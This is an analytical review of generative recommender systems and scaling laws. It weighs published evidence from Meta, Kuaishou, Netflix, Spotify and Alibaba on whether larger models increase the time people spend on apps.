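In 2023, companies began rebuilding their recommenders to work like large language models. A language model reads text as a series of small units called tokens and predicts the next one. A generative recommender treats a person's history on a service as a similar series, and predicts either how the person will respond to an item or which item comes next. Companies adopted this design partly because language models improve predictably as they get larger, a pattern called a scaling law, while most older deep recommenders had stopped improving with size.

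A scaling law for recommenders matters to the strong argument because it quantifies the effect of extra capability. The published laws do this for prediction, but none does it for time spent.

### Actions as tokens

A conventional deep ranker takes in thousands of facts that engineers have prepared by hand, such as the share of recommended cooking videos that a user clicked last month. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, replaced most of these with the raw history. Their model at Meta, HSTU (for "hierarchical sequential transduction unit"), reads a sequence in which items and actions alternate:

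guitar lesson, liked, news clip, skipped, guitar repair, watched to the end, …

To rank a new video, the system adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model estimates

probability of (next action | item 1, action 1, item 2, action 2, …, new video)

To retrieve candidates, the model predicts the next item that the user will respond to positively. Facts that change slowly, such as the accounts a user follows, go into the same sequence at the points where they change. The sequence omits counts and ratios, such as the click rate on cooking videos, because the model can infer them from the individual clicks.

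Standard self-attention turns its scores into weights that add up to 100%, which hides how often something happened. Someone who has watched fifty guitar videos and someone who has watched two can end up with the same weighted average. HSTU doesn't make the weights add up to 100%, so fifty videos count for more than two. On artificial data, this change alone raised the share of cases where the right item ranked in the top ten from 6.2% to 8.9%.

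Each prediction takes a lot of computation because the history is longer, and a ranker may have to score thousands of candidates per request. HSTU processes the history once and reuses the result for whole batches of candidates. Meta could therefore run a ranker that needs 285 times as much computation as the old one and still handle at least 1.5 times as many requests per second.

### Semantic IDs

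Generating the item itself is harder because a video service may have billions of videos and gains more every minute, whereas a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. The usual solution is a semantic ID, a short series of codes that describes an item from the general to the specific. Kuaishou's OneRec gives each video three codes, each with 8,192 possible values (Deng, Wang and colleagues, *OneRec*, 2025). These 24,576 values can form up to 550 billion combinations.

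The codes come from the content and people's behavior. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou feeds each video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and five frames into a network that turns them into lists of numbers. Training makes these lists more similar for videos that appeal to the same users. A clustering method then assigns the codes one level at a time.

Suppose a video's list of numbers is (0.9, 0.3). The first level has a music code centered at (1, 0) and a sports code centered at (0, 1). The video is closer to music, so music becomes its first code, and subtracting the music center leaves (−0.1, 0.3). The second level has codes centered at (0, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.2). The first is closer, and subtracting its center leaves (−0.1, 0), which the third level encodes in the same way. Real codes are numbers without names, but videos that share the first one or two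 codes tend to be similar. The model can therefore apply what it has learned about older videos to a new video with the same codes.

The probability of recommending a video is the product of three predictions:

probability of code 1 × probability of code 2, given code 1 × probability of code 3, given codes 1 and 2

If the probabilities of a video's three codes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, they multiply to give the video a probability of 5.4%. The system can't calculate this for every video, so it generates one code at a time and keeps only the most probable partial IDs, a method called beam search. The early codes are the hardest to predict. Deng and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one code has all the probability, and found 6.00 for the first code, 3.71 for the second and 0.05 for the third.

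An early mistake is also hard to repair, because every later code builds on it. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PROMISE*, tested a generator on Kuaishou's data that kept 1,000 partial IDs at each step. It kept the correct first code 92% of the time, the correct first two codes 37% and the complete ID 23%. They added a small second model that scores 4,000 partial IDs at each step and passes on the best 1,000, which raised the rate for complete IDs to 34%. Scoring 6,000 raised it to 36%. The system can therefore become more accurate by using more computation at the time of the request, without a larger generator.

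*PLUM* (2025) describes Google's version, which starts from a language model pretrained on ordinary text. Google trained the model further on user behavior and on text that ties semantic IDs to words, then trained it to generate the IDs of videos to recommend. Google launched it on YouTube. Tests that removed one ingredient at a time supported both starting from a language model and the extra training.

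### One model in place of a chain

Most services still narrow their candidates in stages, as Instagram Explore does, and even a good final ranker can't recommend a video that an early stage that uses less compute has removed. OneRec replaces these stages with one model that generates recommendations from the user's history.

Deng and colleagues first trained OneRec on sessions that had gone well, judged by criteria such as at least five videos watched, a long total viewing time, and likes or shares. The model learns to produce a list of five videos, in which the choice of each video can depend on the ones before it. A second phase aligns the model with a reward model, which predicts watch time, likes and other responses for a whole list. For 1% of the training examples, OneRec generates 128 lists, the reward model scores them, and training makes the highest-scoring list more probable relative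 to the lowest-scoring one. Using up to 5% of the examples took as much as five times the computation and improved results little.

According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, replacing the chain cut Kuaishou's operating costs to 10.6% of their old level. More than half of the company's serving resources had gone to moving and storing data. The old ranking model used only 11.2% of the chips' computing capacity when it answered requests, compared with 28.8% for the new system.

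The generator alone barely changed how long people used the app. In a one-week test, it raised app time by 0.01% on Kuaishou and 0.06% on Kuaishou Lite, a lighter version of the app. When the generator produced extra candidates and the reward model chose among them by predicted reward, the gains were 0.54% and 1.24%. Almost all the extra time came from that selection step, while the single model had roughly matched the old chain at much lower cost. A company could sensibly launch a generative recommender for the savings alone, so the spread of these systems isn't evidence that they hold people longer.

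### What the scaling laws relate

A recommender scaling law describes how well a model predicts logged behavior as its size, the amount of training data or the computing power changes. Performance is usually measured by the model's error or its hit rate, the share of cases in which the right item is among its top suggestions.

Zhai and colleagues trained HSTU models across a thousandfold range of computing power, ending near the total that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They fitted the hit rate for the top 100 suggestions with

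hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 × ln(C)

where C is the training computation per day. Each doubling of C adds 0.0195 × ln(2) ≈ 0.0135, or 1.35 percentage points. The conventional models did better at the low end, thanks to their hand-prepared facts, but leveled off at about 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). HSTU was still improving at 1.5 trillion. These counts include enormous tables of numbers for individual items, so they aren't comparable with the size of a language model.

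A formula that adds the same amount for each doubling can't hold forever, because a hit rate can't exceed 100%. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, fitted a curve with a ceiling to models at Netflix. Their score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right title, so first place earns 1 and fourth place 0.25. The curve, an offset power law, is

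score = ceiling − (N / N₀)^(−a)

N is the number of parameters, excluding the layers that turn titles into numbers and back. The ceiling, N₀ and a all come from the fit. The second term is the remaining gap to the ceiling, and each doubling of N multiplies it by 2^(−a). With a = 0.32, that factor is about 0.8, so each doubling removes about a fifth of the remaining gap. The table applies this to an invented model with a ceiling of 0.60, next to a curve without a ceiling.

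| Parameters | Score with a ceiling of 0.60 | Gain from the last doubling | Score if each doubling adds 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.500 | | 0.500 |
| 250 million | 0.520 | 0.020 | 0.520 |
| 500 million | 0.536 | 0.016 | 0.540 |
| 1 billion | 0.549 | 0.013 | 0.560 |
| 2 billion | 0.559 | 0.010 | 0.580 |
| 4 billion | 0.567 | 0.008 | 0.600 |

The last doubling adds sixteen times as many parameters as the first but produces two fifths as much improvement. Up to 500 million parameters, however, the two curves are only 0.004 apart, so a company that had tested only the three smallest models could easily mistake one for the other.

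Xu and colleagues covered a wider range, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, and kept the data and the test fixed. The curve with a ceiling cut the fitting error by 48%, 62% and 15% on three kinds of task. Some of that reduction is automatic because the curve has an extra number to adjust. The next table shows the fitted ceilings and the results of a separate one-week comparison between a 1-billion-parameter system and a 2-million-parameter one.

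| What the model predicts | Fitted ceiling | Larger system's gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term taste | 0.311 | +22.5% |
| Short-term engagement | 0.604 | +11.3% |
| Viewing driven by timing or availability | 1.075 | +7.4% |

The third ceiling is above 1, which is impossible for a score, and Xu and colleagues attribute it to estimation error. For short-term engagement, the best models were already close to the ceiling. The larger system gained the most on long-term taste, which is the hardest to predict. It also had a new training objective and better handling of new titles, so size doesn't account for all of the gains in the last column. These gains aren't measured increases in engagement, because Netflix ran the larger model in "shadow", on requests from a million users who never saw its recommendations.

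These ceilings count somewhat against the claim that nobody has hit a limit, since Netflix anticipates one on a task similar to the one the claim concerns. But each ceiling holds only for the current data and training objective, and it limits how well a model can predict what people will watch next, not how long they could be persuaded to watch.

Larger models can also be slower to run, which a scaling curve doesn't show. A service may run a slow model in advance and store its output, which then goes out of date. In Xu and colleagues' tests, scores for short-term engagement fell by 31% when the output was a day old, which would more than cancel the larger system's 11.3% gain. They recovered some of the loss by training the model to predict several upcoming titles instead of only the next one.

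Other companies make similar compromises. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, scaled a ranker for Douyin's advertisements to 15 billion parameters offline but used a 7-billion-parameter version in live traffic, according to *TokenMixer-Large* (2026). Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) splits an advertising model into a heavy part that models the user offline and a light part that runs for each request.

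Scaling laws can still help engineers decide which changes are worth a full training run. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, give the example of adding film genres to the input of a model based on a language model. Adding genres made predictions worse when the model was trained on a small share of the data, but better when it was trained on all of it. Fitting a curve through several small runs can reveal this in advance. Although the title mentions A/B experimentation, the experiments compare retrained models on logged data, and the curves forecast prediction error rather than what live users will do.

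### Live results

The evidence from live use comes from separate launches, and some of those systems are less purely generative than OneRec. ByteDance's *RankMixer* (2025), for example, scales up an ordinary ranking stage. It treats groups of facts about the user and the video as tokens and mixes them with an operation that takes less compute than self-attention.

*GEMs* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Kuaishou, gives a generative recommender access to a user's whole history, which can exceed 100,000 actions. The model processes the latest 256 actions in detail, selects the relevant ones from the few thousand before those, and uses a summary of the rest that the system prepares in advance. It adds the three results together without learned weights, because a model that learns the weights relies almost entirely on the latest actions.

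*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2027) added specialized parts to OneRec for Kwai, the Brazilian version of Kuaishou's app. These parts generate candidates for watch time, sharing and new videos, each with its own quota.

| System | Compared with | Length of test | Metric | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSTU as ranker, Zhai and colleagues | Conventional deep ranker | not given | Main engagement event | +12.4% |
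| | | | Main consumption event | +4.4% |
| OneRec with alignment, Deng and colleagues | Chain of stages | not given | Total watch time | +1.68% |
| OneRec with selection, *OneRec Technical Report* | Chain of stages | 1 week | App time, Kuaishou | +0.54% |
| | | | App time, Kuaishou Lite | +1.24% |
| *RankMixer* | Before its launch on Douyin | not given | App time | +1% |
| | | | Active days | +0.3% |
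| GEMs, Zhou and colleagues | Generator reading the latest 256 actions | 1 week | App time, Kuaishou | +0.13% |
| | | | App time, Kuaishou Lite | +0.17% |
| PROMISE, Guo and colleagues | Generator with ordinary beam search | 1 week | App time per user, Kuaishou | +0.12% |
| | | | App time per user, Kuaishou Lite | +0.16% |
| Multi-Decoder OneRec, Wang and colleagues | OneRec without the specialized parts | 1 week | App time per device, Kwai Brazil | +0.37% |

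For someone who spends two hours a day on an app, a 0.12% increase is about 9 seconds, 0.37% is 27 seconds and 1.24% is a minute and a half.

HSTU's 12.4% is by far the largest figure, but it is a rise in how often users performed one kind of action, not in time spent. Zhai and colleagues also measured a second kind of action, which rose by 4.4% in the same test. When HSTU replaced the main source of candidates instead of the ranker, the lifts were 5.1% and 1.9%.

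### Why the rows do not form a curve

The table can't establish a trend in these lifts by date or model size, partly because the baseline changes. OneRec's lift is over the old chain, while those of GEMs and PROMISE are over generative recommenders that were already in place. *PIT* (2026), which adapts semantic IDs to the individual user, was compared with OneRec's second version in a 24-day test. Later lifts could therefore shrink even as the total improvement over the old chain grows. Adding the lifts together wouldn't give that total, because the gains overlap.

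The choice of metric can change the result by a factor of three or more. PROMISE raised video watch time on Kuaishou by 0.43% but app time per user by only 0.12%, so some of the extra watching probably replaced other activity in the app. Sales gains can be far larger. *OneLoc* (2025) reports that a generative recommender for local businesses raised the value of orders by 21% in a one-week test on Kuaishou. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (Yi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system at 1688, a Chinese wholesale site, raised sales by 3.4% over 15 days in one section of the homepage. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor to OneRec that Kuaishou judged on revenue in part of its local-services business. All of these systems generate semantic IDs, but their gains in order value and app time can't be compared directly.

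Results also vary by service. The same OneRec launch produced more than twice the lift on Kuaishou Lite as on Kuaishou. Lite may have started with a weaker recommender, or its users' time may be easier to gain, but we can't tell which from the lifts alone.

Some of the launches changed the objective along with the model. Multi-Decoder OneRec trains one of its new parts with a reward for long watch time relative to the user's own history, so its 0.37% gain reflects both better modeling and more direct optimization for watch time. Wang and colleagues also found a limit to this optimization. Training includes a penalty that keeps the watch-time part close to the general model. When they removed it, the part's ability to predict what people watched collapsed, and far more of its output consisted of codes that matched no video.

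Most of the tests lasted a week, which is too short to show how creators respond. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that engagement rose while views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. If fewer views discouraged people from posting, viewers would have less to watch months later, and a one-week test would miss the loss. Multi-Decoder OneRec, which reserves a quota for new videos, improved its measure of their reach by 2.09%.

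Companies write papers about launches that worked. They have little reason to describe a model ten times larger that changed nothing, although Netflix did acknowledge, without figures, that some of its deep models had failed in this way. Selection also inflates the published numbers, because a change whose measured lift was high by luck is more likely to be launched and written up. This matters most for small effects, such as the GEMs result on Kuaishou Lite, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06% to 0.27%.

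Older launches on Kuaishou provide a rough check on whether the gains from new models are getting bigger. *Divide and Conquer* (2023) reports that in July 2022, before the generative systems, a new retrieval method raised app time by 0.096% in a three-day test on more than 40 million users. *RecGPT* (2024) reports that an early generative retrieval model, tested a year later, raised watch time by 0.017% over five days. KuaiFormer's gains in 2024 were 0.13% to 0.41%, and those of GEMs and PROMISE fall within that range. The move from a chain to OneRec looks like a larger step, but it rebuilt the whole system, whereas the older launches each replaced one source of candidates.

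### From offline gains to live lifts

If prediction scores converted into live engagement at a steady rate, a scaling law for one would also be a scaling law for the other. Zhai and colleagues give a rough conversion rate. They measure a ranker's error with normalized entropy, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average rate for everyone. They write that a fall of 0.001 generally leads to a 0.5% improvement in the company's main metrics.

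Their own test allows a rough check of the rule, on the assumption that it extends to larger changes.

| Predicted action | Fall in error | Lift implied by the rule | Lift in the live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main engagement event | 0.0137 | 6.9% | 12.4% |
| Main consumption event | 0.0197 | 9.9% | 4.4% |

The action whose prediction improved more had the smaller lift, the opposite of what the rule implies. The rule overestimates that lift by roughly a factor of two and underestimates the other by about as much. It may work better for the small changes that engineers usually test, but it can't predict lift from a scaling curve that spans several doublings. Chen and colleagues at Meta restated the rule in November 2026 as a 0.1% fall in loss corresponding to a gain of more than 0.5%, but they cite the 2024 paper for it and add no new evidence.

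The engagement gained per unit of offline improvement varies even more at Kuaishou. PROMISE improved offline recall, the share of relevant videos in the model's top 1,000, by 46% relative to ordinary beam search, and raised app time per user by 0.12% to 0.16%. Multi-Decoder OneRec improved recall by 1.7% to 5.6% and raised app time by 0.37%. The services and recall measures differ, but by these figures, each 1% improvement in recall came with at least 18 times as large an increase in app time for Multi-Decoder OneRec as for PROMISE.

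The two papers suggest some reasons. Recall over a thousand candidates can rise a lot while the few videos users see change little, particularly when a later stage reranks the candidates, as on Kwai. The specialized parts of Multi-Decoder OneRec also supplied types of video that the general model had been leaving out, such as new videos, and a recall score based on past viewing measures that poorly.

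### Live engagement against model size

No study published in 2026 appears to plot live engagement against model size, leaving aside Meta's statements to investors about scaling. The scaling curves in the 2026 papers plot only offline scores. Some of these papers also report a live test, but each test covers only one model size.

The closest evidence is a small 2025 table in which Deng and colleagues compared three versions of OneRec with Kuaishou's multi-stage recommender on 1% of the traffic.

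| Version | Total watch time | Average watch time per video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | +0.57% | +4.26% |
| 1 billion parameters | +1.21% | +5.01% |
| 1 billion parameters, with alignment | +1.68% | +6.56% |

The first two rows are close to the evidence required for the strong argument, since the versions share a design and a training objective but differ in size. The model with ten times the parameters increased time spent by 0.64 percentage points more than the smaller one, or about 0.19 points per doubling. YouTube's 2019 rankers showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with larger versions adding a few tenths of a percent or less.

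Live results for only two model sizes can't show whether the gain per doubling is constant or already shrinking. The offline results are also ambiguous, because the gains fell sharply at first and then held roughly steady. Doubling the model from 0.05 to 0.1 billion parameters improved accuracy by up to 14.45%, while the steps to 0.2, 0.5 and 1 billion each added between 5% and 6%. Deng and colleagues also give no margin of error for the live figures.

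In the third row, training the model toward lists with higher predicted rewards adds another 0.47 points without increasing its size. On this evidence, fitting the model more closely to the company's objective added nearly three quarters as much as making it ten times larger.

The last column gives some indication of how viewing changed. If both metrics cover the same viewing, a 1.68% rise in total time and a 6.56% rise in time per video mean that people watched about 4.6% fewer videos. They may have skipped less because the recommendations suited them better. The model may also have learned to pick longer videos, which would raise the time per video even if people liked them no more than before. Deng and colleagues report that OneRec did less well on likes and other interactions than on watch time, and name this as a limitation to fix in later versions.

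## How much a current recommender adds over older ones

To measure how much newer generations of recommenders added, we need to compare a current recommender with an old one on the same service, with the same users and catalog. Launch tests compare a new model only with the one it replaces, and chronological feeds show how much people use a service without ranking. In a paper first circulated in November 2025, Zielnicki and colleagues simulated a comparison of current and old recommenders on Netflix, using 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US subscribers and a catalog of roughly 7,000 titles. Netflix didn't put anyone on the old recommenders, so the results depend on a model of how people choose.

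### A model of one day's choice

Each day, a subscriber in the model either watches one title or watches nothing. Every title has a score for that subscriber:

score = (subscriber's tastes · title's features) + recommendation bonus

The first part of the score is the multiplication from matrix factorization, except that a small sequence model computes the subscriber's numbers from what they have watched so far. The bonus applies only if the homepage recommends the title. It is the same for every subscriber, but its size depends on the title and where it appears, since the banner across the top attracts more attention than the eighth row. The full model turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as YouTube's 2016 network, and includes watching nothing as an extra option with a score of zero.

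Suppose there are only three titles, and a subscriber's scores without recommendations are 0 for a drama, −1 for a comedy and −2 for a documentary. A recommendation adds 1. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Choice | Nothing recommended | Drama recommended | Documentary recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 40% | 64% | 37% |
| Comedy | 15% | 9% | 13% |
| Documentary | 5% | 3% | 13% |
| Watch nothing | 40% | 24% | 37% |

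Recommending the drama cuts the chance of a day without viewing from 40% to 24%, while recommending the documentary cuts it only to 37%. A recommendation multiplies each title's appeal by the same factor, so a recommender gains more by recommending titles that already suit the subscriber. A title's own gain also overstates the gain to Netflix, because more than half of the documentary's 8-percentage-point gain comes from the other two titles.

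### Separating the bonus from taste

Netflix recommends crime dramas to people who like them, and those people would watch more crime dramas than others even without the recommendations. Simply comparing people who saw a recommendation with people who didn't would therefore overstate how much recommendations increase viewing.

The November 2025 version of the paper gets around this by using the randomness that Netflix deliberately adds to its homepage to learn more about people's tastes (Kellogg Insight, *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, 2026). If that randomness puts a title on one subscriber's page but not on that of another with the same history, the difference in what they watch reflects the recommendation.

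In a more cautious 2026 version, Zielnicki and colleagues describe the variation as "observational" and treat exposure as "conditionally exogenous". They thus assume that, among subscribers who look alike in the data, whether the homepage shows a title is unrelated to how much they want to watch it. The assumption would fail if the recommender used information that the choice model lacks, such as a search for the title the day before. The estimated bonus would then be too large because it would include viewing that was already likely. The headline estimates are the same in both versions.

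Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a separate randomized experiment. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million Netflix subscribers saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, and fewer from the rest. The researchers then calculated diversion ratios, which measure how much of the boosted titles' extra viewing came from each of the other titles or from days when people would have watched nothing. (In the invented example, about 42% of the documentary's gain comes from days without viewing.) They fitted the choice model to the control group alone, simulated the eight boosts and compared the simulated ratios with the experimental ones. The correlation was 0.86, and the model explained 73% of the variation.

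This is good evidence that the model can predict which titles replace which. It is weaker evidence about total viewing, because only eight of the ratios, one per group, measure whether people watched anything at all. The boosts were also about the size of the changes Netflix routinely tests, which are far smaller than filling the homepage with random titles.

### From random picks to the current system

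For each alternative recommender, the simulation changes the recommended titles but not their number. The table shows engagement, the chance that a subscriber plays something on a given day. Today's level is set at 100, so the 4% loss with matrix factorization appears as 96.

| Recommender | Engagement | Gain over the row above, in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | 84 | | |
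| Most popular titles | 88 | 4 | 4.8% |
| Matrix factorization | 96 | 8 | 9.1% |
| Current system | 100 | 4 | 4.2% |

Personalization adds 12 points over the popularity list. Matrix factorization, a method from the 2000s, accounts for 8 of them, and everything Netflix has added since accounts for the other 4. On this measure, later technology still increased engagement, but by half as much as matrix factorization did. We would expect the opposite if each generation of recommender increased engagement by more than the last.

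Zielnicki and colleagues warn that changing details of the simulation can greatly alter the size of the effects, though not the order of the recommenders. Nobody can play something on more than 100% of days, so later gains may also look smaller partly because there was less room for them.

The matrix factorization model is also a weak baseline. Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version, and they acknowledge that it doesn't represent any system Netflix ran. They present the 4% as a reply to Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, who had doubted that newer methods improved on well-tuned older ones, but a comparison with an untuned model can't settle that dispute. If tuning raised matrix factorization from 96 to 97, the contribution of later technology would fall by a quarter.

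Aridor and colleagues found that one 60-day bundle of updates raised days with a play by 0.21%. At that rate, about 20 bundles, or a little over three years of updates, would add up to the whole 4-point gap between matrix factorization and the current system. Netflix has had much longer than that, so either most bundles added less or their gains overlapped and faded.

A company may have good reason to keep investing in better models even as the gain per user shrinks, because a small percentage can still be worth a lot of money. Internal Netflix estimates imply that replacing its current recommender with matrix factorization would cost about as much now as replacing matrix factorization with a popularity list would have cost in 2015. Netflix had 65 million members then and has more than 300 million now, so a smaller effect on each member can produce a similar total.

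### Selection, exposure and targeting

Zielnicki and colleagues also ask why people are so much more likely to watch the titles Netflix recommends to them. They compare subscribers the system chose to receive a recommendation with average subscribers who didn't receive it, and divide the difference in viewing into three parts. Selection is the part that would exist even without the recommendation, because the chosen subscribers were already more interested in the title. Exposure is the effect of recommending the title to an average subscriber. Targeting is how much larger that effect is for the chosen subscribers.

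For a typical recommended title, selection accounts for 51.3% of the difference, targeting for 41.9% and exposure for 6.8%. Exposure alone roughly triples an average subscriber's chance of watching. If that chance starts at 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure), the published shares imply approximately these numbers of viewers per 1,000 people:

| | Title not recommended | Title recommended |
|---|---|---|
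| Average subscribers | 1 | 3 |
| Subscribers the system chose | 16 | 30 |

The full difference is 30 − 1 = 29 viewers. Selection accounts for 16 − 1 = 15 of them, exposure for 3 − 1 = 2, and targeting for the remaining 12. The targeting effect is 12 because the recommendation adds 30 − 16 = 14 viewers among the chosen subscribers but only 2 among average ones. Of the 30 viewers, 16 would have watched without the recommendation.

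Zielnicki and colleagues interpret the current system's advantage as effective matching because the targeting share is large. Random recommendations work almost entirely through exposure, and with matrix factorization the three parts are about equal. Titles of middling popularity benefit most from targeting. Hits already appeal to nearly everyone, and the most obscure titles may have too small an audience for the system to find. The simulated older systems also concentrate viewing on fewer titles. A standard index of concentration rises by 37.5% under matrix factorization and 42.5% under the popularity list. We would expect the opposite if the current system worked mainly by promoting a few very appealing shows to everyone.

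However, the size of the targeting effect depends heavily on the model's formula. The data determine people's tastes and the size of the bonus, but the model assumes that the bonus is the same for everyone and multiplies a title's existing appeal. A recommendation therefore automatically adds more viewers among people who already like the title, as it did for the drama in the three-title example.

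"Matching" also has a narrow meaning here. The model estimates people's tastes from what they play, so a series counts as a good match whether someone values it or merely finds it hard to resist. Zielnicki and colleagues do not claim that subscribers are better off.

### What the simulation leaves out

A day counts as engaged if the subscriber watches a title for more than a set number of minutes, so one episode counts as much as six. Time spent could change more than the number of engaged days, as it did in Netflix's 60-day test.

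The simulation also leaves out subscriptions. People who got poor recommendations for a year might cancel, which matters more to Netflix than a day without viewing, but 35 days of data is too short a period to show this. Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low because the bonus reflects people's trust in today's recommendations. After weeks of random suggestions, viewers would probably pay less attention to the homepage.

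Keeping the catalog fixed helps isolate the recommender's effect, but it favors the current recommender. Guy Aridor, one of the authors, told Kellogg Insight that a catalog as deep as Netflix's makes sense only if the company can match titles to viewers efficiently. A service with only a popularity list would presumably have bought fewer niche titles, and its list would then perform better than the simulated one does on Netflix's catalog.

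Five of the six authors worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth, Aridor, was a paid contractor. They had access to data that outsiders lack, but also an interest in finding the recommender valuable.

### Podcasts on Spotify

Randomized experiments at Spotify and Alibaba don't need a choice model, but they compare personalized recommendations with popular items. They therefore measure the effect of the larger step to personalization and can't confirm the 4 points that the Netflix study attributes to later technology.

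In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, everyone saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country.

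The neural network raised podcast streams per user by 28.9% over the two weeks, from a low base of 77 per 1,000 users to 99. The share of people who played any podcast rose from 4.8% to 6.5%, and Holtz and colleagues estimate that these additional listeners account for the entire increase. People who would have tried a podcast anyway played slightly fewer. The result doesn't show whether total listening increased, because some of the podcasts may have replaced music.

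The difference between the groups shrank quickly after the test. Holtz and colleagues conclude that people went back to their usual listening once the personalized recommendations stopped, which would mean the recommendations created little lasting habit. But Spotify relaunched the personalized shelf for all users in late May, in a less prominent position. The former control group then got the same kind of recommendations, which could have narrowed the gap even if the other group had formed a habit. The relaunch can't explain any narrowing earlier in May, when neither group had the shelf.

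### Alibaba without personal data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested a much larger loss of personalization on 555,800 Alibaba customers. On an ordinary day in summer 2019, the homepage recommender ran without personal data for a random half of them and recommended popular products instead. The number of different products recommended fell from 4 million to about 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches. The top 1,000 products filled about 90% of the recommendation slots.

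The click rate on recommendations fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the value of purchases made through them fell by 81%. But customers could still use the search bar, which had not changed. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the loss customers made up through search.

| Average change per customer | Homepage recommendations | Search | Share of loss recovered |
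|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | −39.03 | +8.53 | 22% |
| Clicks | −4.42 | +0.31 | 7% |
| Purchase value | −1.106 | +0.584 | 53% |

Purchases through search grew by 6.4%. If that percentage refers to their value, search normally brought in about 9.1 per customer, compared with 1.4 for the homepage, and the combined value of purchases through the two channels fell by only about 5%.

People searched more in categories they had already shown interest in, and their searches became more specific. They also searched 26% more for furniture and groceries, which the popularity-based homepage showed over four times as often as the personalized one. So even unpersonalized recommendations seem to create some demand as well as meet it.

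The Netflix simulation lets people watch titles that the homepage doesn't recommend, but it doesn't let them search more when the recommendations get worse. If Netflix subscribers adapted as Alibaba's customers did, the simulated losses of 12% and 16% would be too high. Netflix subscribers may adapt less, though, because many of them open Netflix without a title in mind and soon lose interest if nothing appeals to them, whereas a shopper who needs a coat knows what to search for.

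## What Meta says AI recommendations did for time spent, 2022 to 2026

On quarterly earnings calls, Meta's executives often say how much the company's recommenders have increased use of its apps. In April 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that AI recommendations had raised time spent on Instagram by more than 24% since the company launched Reels, its short-video format, in 2020. Over those nearly three years, Reels also brought a huge supply of videos from strangers and a full-screen player, so the increase probably includes some of the format's own effect. The figure is closer to the effect of having recommendations at all than to the gain from a better model.

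Later claims cover shorter periods. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg credited recommendation systems with 5% more time on Facebook that quarter and 10% more on Threads, Meta's text-based network. Three months later, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li gave a figure for views of Facebook posts instead of time. In April, Meta (2026) reported lifts in video time. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the only lift Li reported for a ranking release was in sessions, or visits to the app. In *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, Hutchinson (2026) quotes her on the following quarter.

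The table separates increases that Meta attributes to launches from growth between two dates. When Li says launches "drove" an increase, she implies that people who got the changes used the app more than they otherwise would have, though she doesn't describe the tests. Growth between two dates also reflects everything else that changed in the meantime.

| Call | Metric | Change | Period | Launches or growth |
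|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2025 | Time on Facebook | +5% | Third quarter of 2025 | Launches |
| | Time on Threads | +10% | Third quarter of 2025 | Launches |
| | Video time on Instagram | over +30% | One year | Growth |
| Meta, January 2026 | Views of Facebook posts, excluding ads | +7% | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Launches |
| | Time on Threads | +20% | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Launches |
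| | Reels watch time on Instagram, US | over +30% | One year | Growth |
| Meta, April 2026 | Reels time on Instagram | +10% | First quarter of 2026 | Launches |
| | Video time on Facebook, US and Canada | +9% | First quarter of 2026 | Launches |
| | Video time on Facebook, worldwide | over +8% | One quarter | Growth |
| Meta, July 2026 | Sessions on Instagram | +0.15% | One release | Launch |
| | Time on Instagram, worldwide | at least +10% | One year | Growth, "largely" credited to recommendations |
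| | Video time on Facebook, worldwide | +9% | One year | Growth |
| Hutchinson, October 2026 | Reels time on Instagram | over +4% | Third quarter of 2026 | Launches |
| | Time per Instagram user | a record, no figure | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |

Taken at face value, Meta's launch figures support the strong argument better than the research papers do. Netflix's 60-day bundle of updates raised hours viewed by 0.37%, and the generative recommenders at Kuaishou and ByteDance mostly raised time spent by 0.1% to 1.7%. The 10% rise in Reels time within a quarter was far larger, and it came while Meta was training its models on more data.

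### Changes to the recommender

Several of the gains came with models that used more of each person's history. In late 2025 Meta simplified its ranking architecture so that the system could use longer histories. In early 2026 it doubled the length of the histories it uses for training on Instagram and began describing each action in more detail. Longer histories can help because a heavy user's last 1,000 actions might cover only a few days and miss a seasonal interest such as skiing.

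Reading more history can take a lot of computation. Ordinary self-attention compares each action with every earlier one, so 1,000 actions need about 500,000 comparisons and 2,000 need about 2 million. This may be why Meta combined deeper histories with a new architecture and faster processing of live requests in the release behind the 0.15% rise in sessions. Li called that release Meta's largest single ranking improvement for Reels.

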